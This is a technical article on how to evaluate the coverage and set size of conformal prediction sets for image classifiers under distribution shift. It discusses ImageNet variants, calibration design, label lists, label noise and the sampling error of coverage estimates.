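# Measuring coverage and set size of conformal prediction sets for image classifiers under distribution shift

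## What a prediction set promises and how a shift breaks the promise

An image classifier gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a list of dog breeds or plant species. If the picture is blurred or ambiguous, that label may be little better than a guess. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that instead returns a set of labels, sized to contain the true label at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it starting in the late 1990s (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) compares it to differential diagnosis, in which a doctor rules out unlikely conditions and keeps a short list of probable ones.

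The method uses a sample of labeled images to decide how large the sets should be, and its guarantee covers only later images that resemble that sample. Later images often differ because the lighting or the camera changes, or because a classifier trained on photographs is given drawings. Such a change is called distribution shift. Under a shift, the sets may contain the true label much less often than the user asked for, or they may grow too large to be useful. An evaluation therefore has to use shifted images and measure both how often the sets contain the true label and how many labels they hold.

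### Coverage and set size

Suppose the list has $K$ labels. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in many of these experiments, has $K = 1{,}000$. For an image $x$, the *base model* (the trained classifier) outputs a number $\hat p(y \mid x)$ for each label $y$. These numbers are called *label probabilities* because they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Conformal prediction doesn't need them to match the real chance that each label is correct. A model may report 60% confidence where the real chance is 99%, or the reverse, and Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, call such discrepancies very common.

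A *prediction set* $C(x)$ is the list of labels that the method returns for image $x$. The user chooses the *error rate* $\alpha$, the share of images for which the set is allowed to miss the true label, and the aim is

$$P\big(Y \notin C(X)\big) \le \alpha .$$

The *target coverage* is $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.10$ means a target of 90%. Given $m$ test images $x_1, \dots, x_m$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_m$, an evaluator computes

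$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[y_j \in C(x_j)\big], \qquad \text{set size} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |C(x_j)| ,$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the true label is in the set and 0 if it isn't, and $|C(x_j)|$ is the number of labels in the set. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, use the same two formulas and call the second one "inefficiency". The *coverage gap* is target coverage minus measured coverage: a target of 90% and a measurement of 81% leave a gap of 9 percentage points.

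### Split conformal prediction with the THR score

The simplest version of the method, and the one that most comparisons start from, is split conformal prediction, or *SplitCP*. With the simplest score it goes like this:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled images that the base model did not see in training. This is the *calibration set*.
2. For each calibration image, look up the probability that the base model gave to the true label, $s_i = \hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$.
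3. Sort these $n$ numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, rounding down. This number is the threshold $\tau$.
4. For a new image, return every label whose probability reaches the threshold: $C(x) = \{\,y : \hat p(y \mid x) \ge \tau\,\}$.

From then on the threshold stays as it is, and nobody has to label anything further.

The *score* is the number compared with the threshold. Here it is the label's own probability, a choice called *THR* (LAC in some papers). Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) introduced it in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* and proved that, if the label probabilities were the true ones, keeping the labels above one common threshold would give the smallest average set of any rule with the same coverage. A real base model only estimates the true probabilities, so the theorem is a reason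 to expect small sets from THR, not a guarantee. Other scores include APS and RAPS, which add up probabilities down the ranking. Some texts put a minus sign in front of the score, so that a high value means a poor fit, and count from the other end, which gives the same sets.

### An example with 19 calibration images

With $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.10$, $k = \lfloor 0.10 \times 20 \rfloor = 2$, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. In an invented example, the 19 true-label probabilities start at 0.04, 0.11, 0.19, 0.27 and climb to 0.99, which makes the threshold 0.11. For a new photograph, the base model gives 0.58 to beagle, 0.24 to basset hound, 0.12 to bloodhound, and spreads the remaining 0.06 over everything else. The prediction set is therefore beagle, basset hound and bloodhound. If the dog is a foxhound, the set does not contain the true label.

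The set misses the true label when the new image's true-label probability is below the threshold, which is the second-lowest of the 19 calibration scores. Assuming no two of the 20 numbers are equal, this happens exactly when at most one calibration score is lower than the new number, so that the new number ranks lowest or second-lowest of the 20. If it is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, the chance of a miss is 2 in 20, and coverage is 90%.

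Angelopoulos and colleagues give the general formula. Without ties, the probability that the set contains the true label is

$$\frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil}{n+1},$$

which never falls below $1-\alpha$ and never exceeds it by more than $1/(n+1)$. With the 25,000 calibration images that Kasa, Zhang and colleagues took from ImageNet, the excess is at most 0.004 percentage points. Ties can push coverage higher.

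Leaving out the $n+1$ in the rule can noticeably raise the miss rate in small samples. With 20 calibration images, setting the threshold so that exactly 10% of them fall below it puts it at the third-lowest score. A new image then falls short if its score ranks among the lowest three of 21, which happens 14.3% of the time. The proper rule gives $k = \lfloor 0.10 \times 21 \rfloor = 2$ and a miss rate of 9.5%. With fewer than nine calibration images, $k$ is zero at this error rate. No score is then low enough to serve as the threshold, so the prediction set must include every label to keep the guarantee.

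### Where exchangeability comes in

The argument above relies only on counting except for one step, which assumes that the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. That step requires the images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the 20 images were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Because SplitCP applies one fixed function to every image, the scores are exchangeable too. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) states that the new score's rank is then equally likely to be any value from 1 to $n+1$.

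Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are images split at random into two groups. Kasa and Taylor split ImageNet's validation images in half this way ten times, each time using one half for calibration and the other for testing. With a target coverage of 0.90, THR on a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional neural network) reached 0.899 with an average of 2.05 labels per set.

The rest of the argument holds for any 20 distinct numbers, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the base model. A bad model gives true labels low probabilities, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger, but the sets still contain the true label at the guaranteed rate. The base model's training images can also come from a different source, because only the calibration and test images have to be exchangeable with one another. Calibrating on images from the training set breaks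 the argument. The base model has fitted those images, so their true-label probabilities are too high. This makes the threshold too high, and the true-label probabilities of new images fall below it too often.

### When the true-label probabilities fall

Suppose the test images shift but the threshold stays at 0.11. In an example with 20 test images, the base model gives the true labels of the unshifted versions probabilities of 0.05, 0.09, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.34, 0.45, and thirteen higher values. Two of these are below the threshold. Fog or blur then reduces every true-label probability to a half, or to a quarter, of its original value.

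| True-label probabilities | Seven lowest values | Misses out of 20 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 0.05, 0.09, 0.15, 0.20, 0.26, 0.34, 0.45 | 2 | 90% |
| Halved | 0.025, 0.045, 0.075, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.225 | 4 | 80% |
| Quartered | 0.0125, 0.0225, 0.0375, 0.05, 0.065, 0.085, 0.1125 | 6 | 70% |

The threshold stays the same because SplitCP has no step that updates it. The shifted images, however, are no longer equally likely to take any rank, and they cluster near the bottom of the order.

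Real shifts do have this effect. In 2024, Kasa, Zhang and colleagues compared a range of datasets and found that the average probability of the true label was lower where average entropy, a measure of how widely the base model spreads its probabilities over the labels, was higher. They then calibrated a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a target coverage of 0.90 and kept the threshold. Coverage was 0.81 on ImageNet-V2, a second test set that its makers collected by closely following the original procedure, and 0.50 on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, cartoons and other renderings. On photographs with artificially altered contrast, coverage fell from 0.83 at the mildest of five levels to 0.09 at the harshest. It was 0.03 on ImageNet-A, but the makers of that dataset picked images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, so a ResNet-50 was bound to do very badly on them. I think the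 ImageNet-V2 result is more worrying for anyone who hopes that a small shift does little harm.

A shift can also push coverage above the target, so that the sets are larger than they need to be. Wang and colleagues (2025) look at test data that mix the same kinds of images as the calibration data in different proportions. Coverage falls below the target when the test data contain more of the hard kinds and rises above it when they contain more of the easy kinds.

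Set size is a poor indicator of lost coverage. With THR, every label in the set has a probability of at least $\tau$, and the probabilities add up to 1, so a set can never hold more than $1/\tau$ labels, which means at most nine in the example. If the base model spreads its probabilities thinly over hundreds of labels, the set may be empty. Kasa and Taylor report that sets grow under shift, and the ResNet-50's sets grew from 2.05 labels on ImageNet to 3.37 on ImageNet-R, while coverage fell to 0.504. But with THR, the sets of all four transformer models (a newer type of network) in the same experiments shrank. ViT-B's sets shrank the most, from 1.19 labels to 0.95, as coverage dropped from 0.900 to 0.581. An average below one label means that some sets were empty.

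### Why neither number is enough

High coverage and small sets are each easy to achieve alone. A classifier that returns all 1,000 labels for every image has perfect coverage. Returning all the labels for 90% of images and none for the rest meets a 90% target exactly, but the sets average 900 labels and are useless. A classifier that returns only its best guess always has a set size of one. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet-50 of Kasa and colleagues returned 3.4 labels on average, but its sets contained the true label only 3% of the time.

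A prediction set is *informative* when it excludes most labels and usually contains the true one. Kasa and Taylor use the word more narrowly, for sets that are not too large, and treat coverage as a separate requirement.

### An average over images

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average, over test images and over random draws of the calibration set. Coverage with any one calibration set can be somewhat above or below the target. With a 90% target, a user who gets a set for a badly blurred photograph can't conclude that this set has a 90% chance of containing the true label, because higher coverage on easy photographs may offset lower coverage on blurred ones.

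The same goes for classes. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two overlapping classes, one of which makes up 95% of the data. The common class gets almost full coverage, while the rare class may get very little. This can happen because a rule that always returned only the common class would already have 95% coverage.

Kasa and Taylor found this on PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. Overall coverage stayed at about the 0.90 target, but between 43% and 74% of the species fell below it, depending on the base model and the score. That count somewhat overstates the problem, since a species with fewer than ten test images drops below 90% after a single miss. Average coverage across species avoids this distortion and was also low, at 0.505 for THR with a ResNet-152, a deeper version of the ResNet-50.

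Calibrating a separate threshold for each class guarantees coverage for each class, provided there are enough labelled images of each. There is no similar fix for individual images. Sadinle and colleagues cite Lei and Wasserman's result that, when inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed the target coverage for every possible input, whatever the distribution of the data, would have to return every label.

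## Choosing the shifted images, the calibration images and the list of labels

An evaluator has to choose the shifted images, the labelled images that will set the threshold, and the labels a set may contain. The images in ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A were collected for different reasons, and those in ImageNet-A were collected by running a ResNet-50, so a ResNet-50's coverage on the three test sets should not be read as three points on a single scale of difficulty. The choice of calibration images alone can raise coverage from 30% to 80%, with the same kind of classifier and the same shift.

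### What each test set changes

Seven test sets recur in this literature. The counts are those that Kasa and colleagues and Kasa and Taylor give.

| Test set | What differs from the unshifted images | Test images | Classes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | A second collection by the same procedure | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and drawings instead of photographs | 30,000 | 200 |
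| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 | 200 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruptions at five severities | 50,000 per corruption and severity | 1,000 |
| iWildCam | Animals photographed by cameras in new places | 42,791 | 182 |
| RxRx1 | Microscope images of cells from new experimental batches | 34,432 | 1,139 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from 2016–2018 instead of 2002–2013 | 22,108 | 62 |

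ImageNet-R brings a large and visible change of style, but it also covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Those classes may be easier or harder for the base model than the other 800, so coverage could differ on them even if every picture were an ordinary photograph. An easy control is to apply the same threshold to ordinary validation photographs of those 200 classes and measure the drop in coverage from that baseline. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, which leaves about 5,000 for this after half have gone into calibration. ImageNet-A needs the same control.

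ImageNet-C allows a more controlled comparison because an evaluator can test the same photograph with and without the shift. It contains copies of the ImageNet validation images altered by 19 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage), each at five severities. The object and the recorded label stay the same, so a drop in coverage on the corrupted copies comes from the corruption. The severities also show how much damage a method tolerates before it fails. But the damage is artificial, and a real camera fault may not look like any of the 19 corruptions.

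"Average coverage on ImageNet-C" depends on which corruptions are averaged. Kasa and colleagues use all 19, and Kasa and Taylor use four. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses Gaussian noise, defocus blur and fog. The choice matters a great deal, since the ResNet-50's coverage at the highest severity was 0.78 for brightness and 0.09 for contrast.

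iWildCam, RxRx1 and FMoW belong to WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts arose in practice. Each comes with labelled validation images from the old conditions, such as 7,314 photographs from the cameras that supplied the training data for iWildCam. A result on one of them bears directly on one kind of deployment and only loosely on others. Several things can also change at once. A camera in a new place has a different background, but it probably also photographs a different mix of animals. SplitCP lost only 3 to 6 percentage points of coverage on these three sets, though Kasa and colleagues used a different network for FMoW than for the other two, so the losses don't rank the shifts.

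### Whether ImageNet-V2 is a shift at all

The ResNet-50 that Kasa and Taylor tested classified 76% of the original validation images correctly and 63% of the V2 images. With 10,000 images, a coverage near 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the nine-point coverage gap is too large to be due to chance.

The actual cause is less clear. For years researchers have picked network designs by their accuracy on the original validation images. If the networks have come to suit those images, calibrating on them is a weaker form of the mistake of calibrating on training images, and the threshold is too strict for any new photograph, even one from an unchanged source. Kasa and Taylor point out that no convincing error bounds exist for networks of this size, which makes it hard to conclude that V2 is a true shift. They adopt the hypothesis that it is a small shift, which comes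 from the paper that introduced V2, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019).

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 to how its images were selected. The selection process matched new photographs to old ones by the share of human annotators who agreed with the label. This share was estimated from a small number of annotators per image, so some photographs were included because their estimate was too high by chance. With a correction for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. On this account, the V2 images differ from the originals mostly in being a little harder to label.

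V2 is therefore a good way to test whether coverage holds when the data collection is carefully repeated, but it is poorly suited to testing coverage on images from a new camera or a new country. It also has only ten images per class, which is too few to draw conclusions about single classes.

### ImageNet-A and the network that selected it

The photographs in ImageNet-A are unmodified, and people can classify them. A ResNet-50's accuracy on them is close to zero by construction. Kasa and Taylor measured 0.03%, or about two images out of 7,500.

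The selection also lowers coverage. THR adds labels from most to least probable, and the top label is wrong on nearly all of these images, so a set nearly always needs at least two labels to include the true one. A coverage of 0.03 doesn't estimate a ResNet-50's coverage on hard photographs in general, because the makers left out all the hard photographs that it classified correctly.

ImageNet-A also distorts comparisons between networks. On this dataset, a ResNet-152 reached 6% accuracy and a ViT-B 43%, and THR coverage was 0.03 for the ResNet-50, 0.18 for the ResNet-152 and 0.49 for the ViT-B. On ImageNet-V2, the coverage of the same three networks differed by about one percentage point. The ViT-B is the better classifier, but a network no better than the ResNet-50 would also score higher than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A if some of its mistakes were different. ImageNet-A is more useful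 for comparing methods on one base model, preferably one unlike a ResNet-50.

### Which images set the threshold

In *source calibration*, an evaluator computes the threshold from ordinary photographs and applies it to drawings, which tests whether coverage holds under the shift. In *target calibration*, the evaluator computes the threshold from labelled drawings and tests it on other drawings. If the evaluator splits the drawings at random, the two groups are exchangeable, and SplitCP reaches its target coverage however much the drawings differ from the photographs.

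Siahkali and colleagues tested both source and target calibration on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered the contrast, brightness and position of the images, added noise, and set a target coverage of 80%. At the strongest shift in their main results, source calibration gave 30% coverage with an average of 0.83 labels per set, while target calibration gave 80% coverage with an average of 5.06, about half of the ten labels. The classifier is equally unreliable in both cases, and the choice of calibration determines whether this leads to missed labels or larger sets.

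Papers use the phrase "distribution shift" for both designs, so a reader has to check which one produced a result. Huang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, proposed SAPS, a score that keeps the highest label probability and replaces all the others with a constant weight per rank. To test it on shifted data, they split ImageNet-V2 into 5,000 calibration and 5,000 test images, and SAPS gave smaller sets than APS and RAPS. None of their networks had trained on V2, so the experiment shows that the size advantage carries over to harder images, but it doesn't test whether coverage would have held with a threshold from ordinary ImageNet.

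Mixing clean and shifted images in both the calibration and test groups has the same effect. Thopalli, Narayanaswamy and Thiagarajan, in *The Surprising Utility of Group Partitioning in Improving Conformal Prediction*, calibrated and tested on equal numbers of clean and corrupted ImageNet images. With THR and one common threshold for SwinV2-B, a transformer network, coverage averaged 90.08% over the ImageNet-C corruptions, as it had to when both groups contained the same mixture. Overall coverage of 90% on such a mixture could mean 97% on the clean half and 83% on the corrupted half.

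Thopalli and colleagues set out to reduce this kind of uneven coverage. They grouped images by an estimate of how likely each image was. Their measure of the coverage gap across groups fell from 7.27 to 1.73 percentage points, while the average set grew from 10.9 to 24.7 labels. The result is useful, but only to someone who already has labelled images of the corruptions they will face.

Target calibration, also called oracle recalibration, is still useful as a reference because it gives the set size that a given score needs to reach the target coverage on the shifted images, but its results shouldn't count as evidence of robustness. This caveat doesn't apply to methods that use shifted images without their true labels. For example, the pseudo-calibration that Siahkali and colleagues study computes its threshold from shifted images and treats the base model's own predictions as their labels.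 Its coverage can fail, so testing it on shifted images can show whether it is robust.

Source calibration needs a control that applies the same threshold to unshifted images not used for calibration. With 25,000 images each in the calibration and control sets, coverage should be within about half a percentage point of the target. A larger difference suggests an error in the code or the split.

### Corrupted copies of the calibration images

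ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the ImageNet validation images, and evaluators compute thresholds from half of the originals. Kasa and Taylor list ImageNet-C at 50,000 images, the size of the whole validation set, so their test images apparently included corrupted copies of the 25,000 photographs they used to compute the threshold.

The overlap between calibration and test images distorts SplitCP's results only slightly. If a corruption were so mild that it changed nothing, coverage on the copies of the calibration images would be 90% by construction, because the threshold is set so that a tenth of their scores fall below it. Coverage on the other half would vary around 90% by chance. The overlap therefore pulls average coverage towards the target and makes results look steadier across random splits. With 25,000 calibration images, the chance variation is around 0.3 percentage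 points, which is negligible compared with the coverage lost to corruption.

Using the same photographs for tuning and for the shifted images may matter more for a method that takes more than a single threshold from the clean images. The method of Siahkali and colleagues also tunes a cut-off for uncertainty on labelled clean images. In their main experiments, on CIFAR and the handwritten digits of MNIST, they made the shifted images from the same photographs they had used for tuning. They then repeated the comparison with four separate groups of 2,500 images. Their method's coverage changed by up to 7.7 percentage points, and every other method's by at most 0.9. The separate groups were also smaller than the original ones, so the overlap may not account for all of the 7.7 points.

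An evaluator can avoid the problem by dividing the photographs before corrupting them. For ImageNet, Siahkali and colleagues used 25,000 clean photographs for source calibration, 5,000 for tuning, 5,000 for training an auxiliary network and 15,000 for testing. They made corrupted images only from the last group, using half for target calibration and half for the test.

### A list of 1,000 labels or of 200

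An ImageNet classifier outputs probabilities for 1,000 classes, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each contain only 200 of those classes. An evaluator can let the prediction sets include any of the 1,000 labels, which matches a deployment where nobody knows which classes will appear, or restrict them to the 200 labels in the dataset.

There are two ways to apply the short list, and they give different results. Deleting the other 800 labels from the finished set can only make it smaller. With THR it leaves coverage exactly as it was, since the true label is always among the 200 and its probability hasn't changed. The alternative is to delete the 800 labels before computing probabilities, so that those of the short list $L$ add up to 1:

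$$\hat p_L(y \mid x) = \frac{\hat p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in L} \hat p(y' \mid x)} .$$

No remaining probability can fall, and most rise. At an unchanged threshold, coverage can only go up, while the sets may grow or shrink.

This example uses the earlier threshold of 0.11 and an invented drawing whose true label has a probability of 0.08. Another label on the short list has 0.20, and the remaining 198 share 0.12 in tiny portions. Two labels outside the list have 0.30 and 0.15, and the others outside it share the remaining 0.15.

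| Label list | Probabilities of the labels in the set | Set size | True label in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 | No |
| 800 deleted from the finished set | 0.20 | 1 | No |
| 800 deleted before computing probabilities | 0.50, 0.20 | 2 | Yes |

The calibration images should be ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes as the test images, with probabilities computed over the same 200 labels. If the threshold comes from probabilities over 1,000 labels instead, computing the test probabilities over only 200 raises them relative to the calibration probabilities, and the measurement understates the damage from the shift.

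Published results often don't make clear which list of labels was used. Kasa and colleagues, for example, don't state theirs for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. In a supplementary experiment on ImageNet-A, ECP, their method of enlarging sets when the base model's probabilities are widely spread, averaged 204 labels per set, which is impossible with a list of 200. Coverage was 0.58. But their main results give 15.1 labels and a coverage of 0.27 for the same version of ECP on the same test set, so the 204 may be a misprint or come from a different set-up.

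The ImageNet-R comparison in Siahkali and colleagues has a related problem. Most of their methods score a label by its margin, which is the network's raw output for that label minus the highest raw output for any other. They state that these methods choose among the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, while ECP "follows its official code", but they don't say which list of labels that code uses. Their ECP run gave 72.15% coverage with an average of 23.13 labels per set, very close to the 72% and 23.3 that Kasa and colleagues published, so both runs probably used the same list.

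The paper doesn't make clear whether ECP chose among 1,000 labels or 200, as the margin-based methods did. If it chose among 1,000, it had a harder task, because removing 800 competing labels can raise the true label's margin but never lower it. The proposed method's coverage of 97.16% would then be partly due to its shorter list. If ECP also used 200 labels, this problem doesn't arise. Because ECP's label list is uncertain, the paper's ImageNet-R results are weak evidence for ranking it against the other methods.

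### Wrong labels and several right ones

An evaluator can only check a prediction set against the recorded label, and some recorded labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong.

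Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels, $c_1$ the coverage on correctly labelled images, and $c_0$ the share of mislabelled images whose set happens to contain the wrong label. Then

$$\text{measured coverage} = (1-e)\,c_1 + e\,c_0 .$$

Suppose 6% of the calibration labels are wrong ($e = 0.06$) and the prediction sets contain 30% of those wrong labels ($c_0 = 0.30$). For measured coverage to be 90%, the sets must then contain 93.8% of the labels that are correct ($c_1 = 0.938$). The wrong labels have low probabilities, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger than a 90% target requires. Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues (2023) reached a similar but more general conclusion in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise*: if the errors make labels more variable, sets calibrated on noisy labels tend to cover the correct labels at least as often as intended.

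Label errors become a bigger problem at high coverage targets. If 6% of labels are wrong and the target is 95%, the sets must contain the wrong label for at least a sixth of the mislabelled images, even if they never miss a correct label. At 99%, that rises to five sixths. Kasa and Taylor found that sets on unshifted ImageNet averaged 32 labels at a 99% target, compared with 2 labels at 90% with a slightly different ResNet-50. Label errors may explain part of that growth, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of images that are hard to classify.

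Under a shift, a change in label quality can look like a loss of robustness. If 6% of the calibration labels and 10% of the new test labels are wrong, the figures above give a measured coverage of 87.4%, a gap of 2.6 percentage points even if the images themselves have not changed. This could affect ImageNet-V2, R and A, whose makers labelled new images. ImageNet-C keeps the labels of the original photographs, so its share of wrong labels is the same at every severity.

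Many photographs also have more than one right label. A picture of a desk may show a keyboard and a mouse, but ImageNet records only one of the three. In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for the validation images and allowed several per image. About 3,200 of the 50,000 images ended up with no label.

With such labels, an evaluator can count a set as correct if it contains any right label, which gives higher coverage than requiring all of them. One right label is enough for a person who wants to know what the picture mainly shows, but someone searching for every picture that contains a keyboard needs that label in the set. The new labels can also be used for the corrupted copies in ImageNet-C, as long as the objects remain recognisable, but not for V2, R or A, which contain different images.

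### The choices in order

1. Name the change that the classifier is likely to meet, and pick the test set whose construction comes closest: ImageNet-C for image damage, ImageNet-R for a change of style, a WILDS set for new places, batches or years. Add ImageNet-V2 as a test of mere re-collection.
2. Find out whether anyone selected the images with a network like the base model. If so, don't use the result to judge that network.
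3. Fix the label list. If it is shorter than the classifier's own, apply it before calibration and say whether the probabilities were computed over the short list.
4. Divide the original photographs into calibration, tuning and test groups. Only then corrupt them, and only the groups that need it.
5. Compute the threshold from unshifted images and check it on other unshifted images of the same classes as the test set.
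6. Set aside some labelled shifted images for oracle recalibration, and report that result separately.
7. Decide what counts as a right label. Where corrected labels exist, report coverage against both the recorded and the corrected ones.

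## Measuring coverage

On ImageNet-V2, the coverage of Kasa and Taylor's ResNet-50 with THR was nine percentage points below its 90% target, too large a gap to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are harder to judge because coverage also varies randomly with the choice of calibration and test images.

### The calibration draw and the test draw

Suppose first that the test set is infinitely large and comes from the same source as the calibration set. Coverage then depends only on where the threshold happened to land. To see how much it varies, replace each calibration score with the share of new images whose true labels score lower. Without ties, these shares are independent random numbers, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, so the miss rate is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ such numbers. It follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for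 quantities between 0 and 1, and so does coverage. The mean and standard deviation of coverage are

$$\mu = 1-\frac{k}{n+1}, \qquad \text{SD}_{\text{cal}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n+2}} .$$

At a 90% target, the standard deviation of the true coverage is about 0.002 with 25,000 calibration images, 0.009 with 1,000 and 0.03 with 100. A user with 1,000 calibration images should therefore expect a true coverage between about 88% and 92%. This coverage stays the same for as long as the user keeps the threshold.

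A finite test set adds binomial error. If the true coverage is $c$ and the $m$ test images are independent, measured coverage has a standard deviation of

$$\text{SD}_{\text{test}} = \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{m}} .$$

The binomial standard error of measured coverage is 0.004 for 10,000 images at a coverage of 0.81, and 0.03 for a 100-image window of a stream at a coverage of 0.90.

If ImageNet-V2, where coverage was 0.809, were exchangeable with the calibration images, both errors would apply. Together they would give a standard deviation of about

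$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{25{,}000}+\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)} \approx 0.0035 .$$

The measured drop is about 25 times as large.

The binomial formula fails when test images are not independent. ImageNet-C applies 19 corruptions at five severities to 50,000 photographs, which gives 4.75 million test images. At a coverage of 0.5, the formula gives an error of 0.0002. If the 95 copies of each photograph were always all covered or all missed, the real error would be about ten times that. Wildlife cameras cause a similar problem, because pictures from one camera share a background and often an animal. A simple remedy is to resample photographs with all their copies, or cameras with all their pictures, recompute coverage each time, and report how much it varies.

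### What repeated calibration splits average out

Many papers average their results over several random splits of the images into calibration and test sets. Kasa and Taylor used ten splits. On unshifted images, this average approaches the target whatever the pool of images contains. An average of 0.900 is therefore a good check of the code, but it is little evidence of coverage on images from outside the pool.

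The ten runs on ImageNet-V2 used ten different thresholds but the same 10,000 test images, so averaging them removes none of the sampling error from the test set. Averaging removes only part of the calibration error, because every calibration half comes from the same 50,000 photographs and any two halves share about half of their images. Even with unlimited splits, the remaining calibration error would be roughly as large as the error from calibrating once on all 50,000, which is 0.0013.

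The spread over splits can therefore make a result look much more precise than it is. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) reports a THR coverage of 0.879 ± 0.000 on ImageNet-V2 for DINOv2-B, a network pre-trained on images without labels. With at most 10,000 test images, the binomial error is at least 0.003, so the ± 0.000 can't include it.

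### Coverage by class

Let $c_k$ be the coverage measured on the $m_k$ test images of class $k$. The unweighted average over classes, which Kasa and Taylor call macro coverage, and its binomial error are

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k , \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k(1-c_k)}{m_k}} .$$

The average of per-class coverage equals ordinary coverage if every class has the same number of test images, as in ImageNet-V2. It is useful when some classes are rare. A class with a single test image contributes either 0 or 1, but this noise largely cancels out over hundreds of classes.

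Accidents don't cancel out when an evaluator counts the classes below target. Suppose every class has a true coverage of exactly 0.90 and ten test images. A class counts as below target if its sets miss at least two of the ten true labels, which has a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.26 .$$

About 260 of 1,000 classes would then seem to fail, although none does. More images don't solve the problem:

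| Test images per class | Classes measured below 0.90 | Classes measured below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 26% | 7% |
| 25 | 46% | 3% |
| 50 | 38% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 42% | 0.1% |

The middle column varies unevenly because a class's measured coverage can take only certain values. With ten images, a class can score exactly 0.90, but with 25 the nearest possible scores are 0.88 and 0.92. In very large samples the share approaches one half, since a class whose true coverage equals the target is as likely to score below it as above. Counting classes below a lower line, such as 0.80, works much better once each class has at least 25 images. An evaluator can also compare the count with the number expected by chance for the actual class sizes.

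The average absolute distance between class coverage and the target, which Fillioux and colleagues call CovGap, has the same weakness. If true coverage is 0.90 for every class, chance alone produces an expected CovGap of 0.070 with ten images per class and 0.118 with five. For versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Fillioux and colleagues report a CovGap of 0.060 to 0.086 on ordinary ImageNet and 0.121 to 0.128 on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-V2 has ten images per class, so chance could account for more than half of its CovGap. If half of those images were used for calibration, leaving about five per class for evaluation, chance could account for nearly all of it.

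A separate threshold for each class should help, but rare classes have few calibration images from which to set one. Kasa and Taylor tried this method on the plant photographs of PlantNet-300k. For THR with a ResNet-152, the share of species with coverage below target fell from 72% to 43%, and average coverage across species rose from 0.505 to 0.676. The average set grew from 1.5 to 12.7 labels. Kasa and Taylor attribute the remaining failures partly to the high variance of small samples.

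Variance can explain why many species fall below 0.90, but not why the average over more than a thousand species is 0.676. The proper rule includes any species with fewer than nine calibration images in every set, so those species are always covered. The average should therefore be at least about 0.90 if the calibration and test photographs of each species are exchangeable. A more likely cause is that thresholds were computed from very few images without that rule. If a species has one calibration image and its score becomes the threshold, on average half of new images of that species will score below it.

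### Class coverage on shifted images

Fillioux and colleagues also measured class coverage under shift, using thresholds set on ordinary ImageNet. They kept each pre-trained network fixed and trained only a final layer, but they don't make clear whether they trained it on ordinary ImageNet or on the shifted dataset. If they used the shifted dataset, their test would be milder than Kasa and Taylor's.

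On ImageNet-A, overall coverage for CLIP was 0.912 with APS and 0.624 with RAPS. With APS, most classes had coverage near the target, and the number of classes fell with distance from it. With RAPS, class coverage was spread almost evenly from very low to very high values. APS achieved its better coverage with much larger sets.

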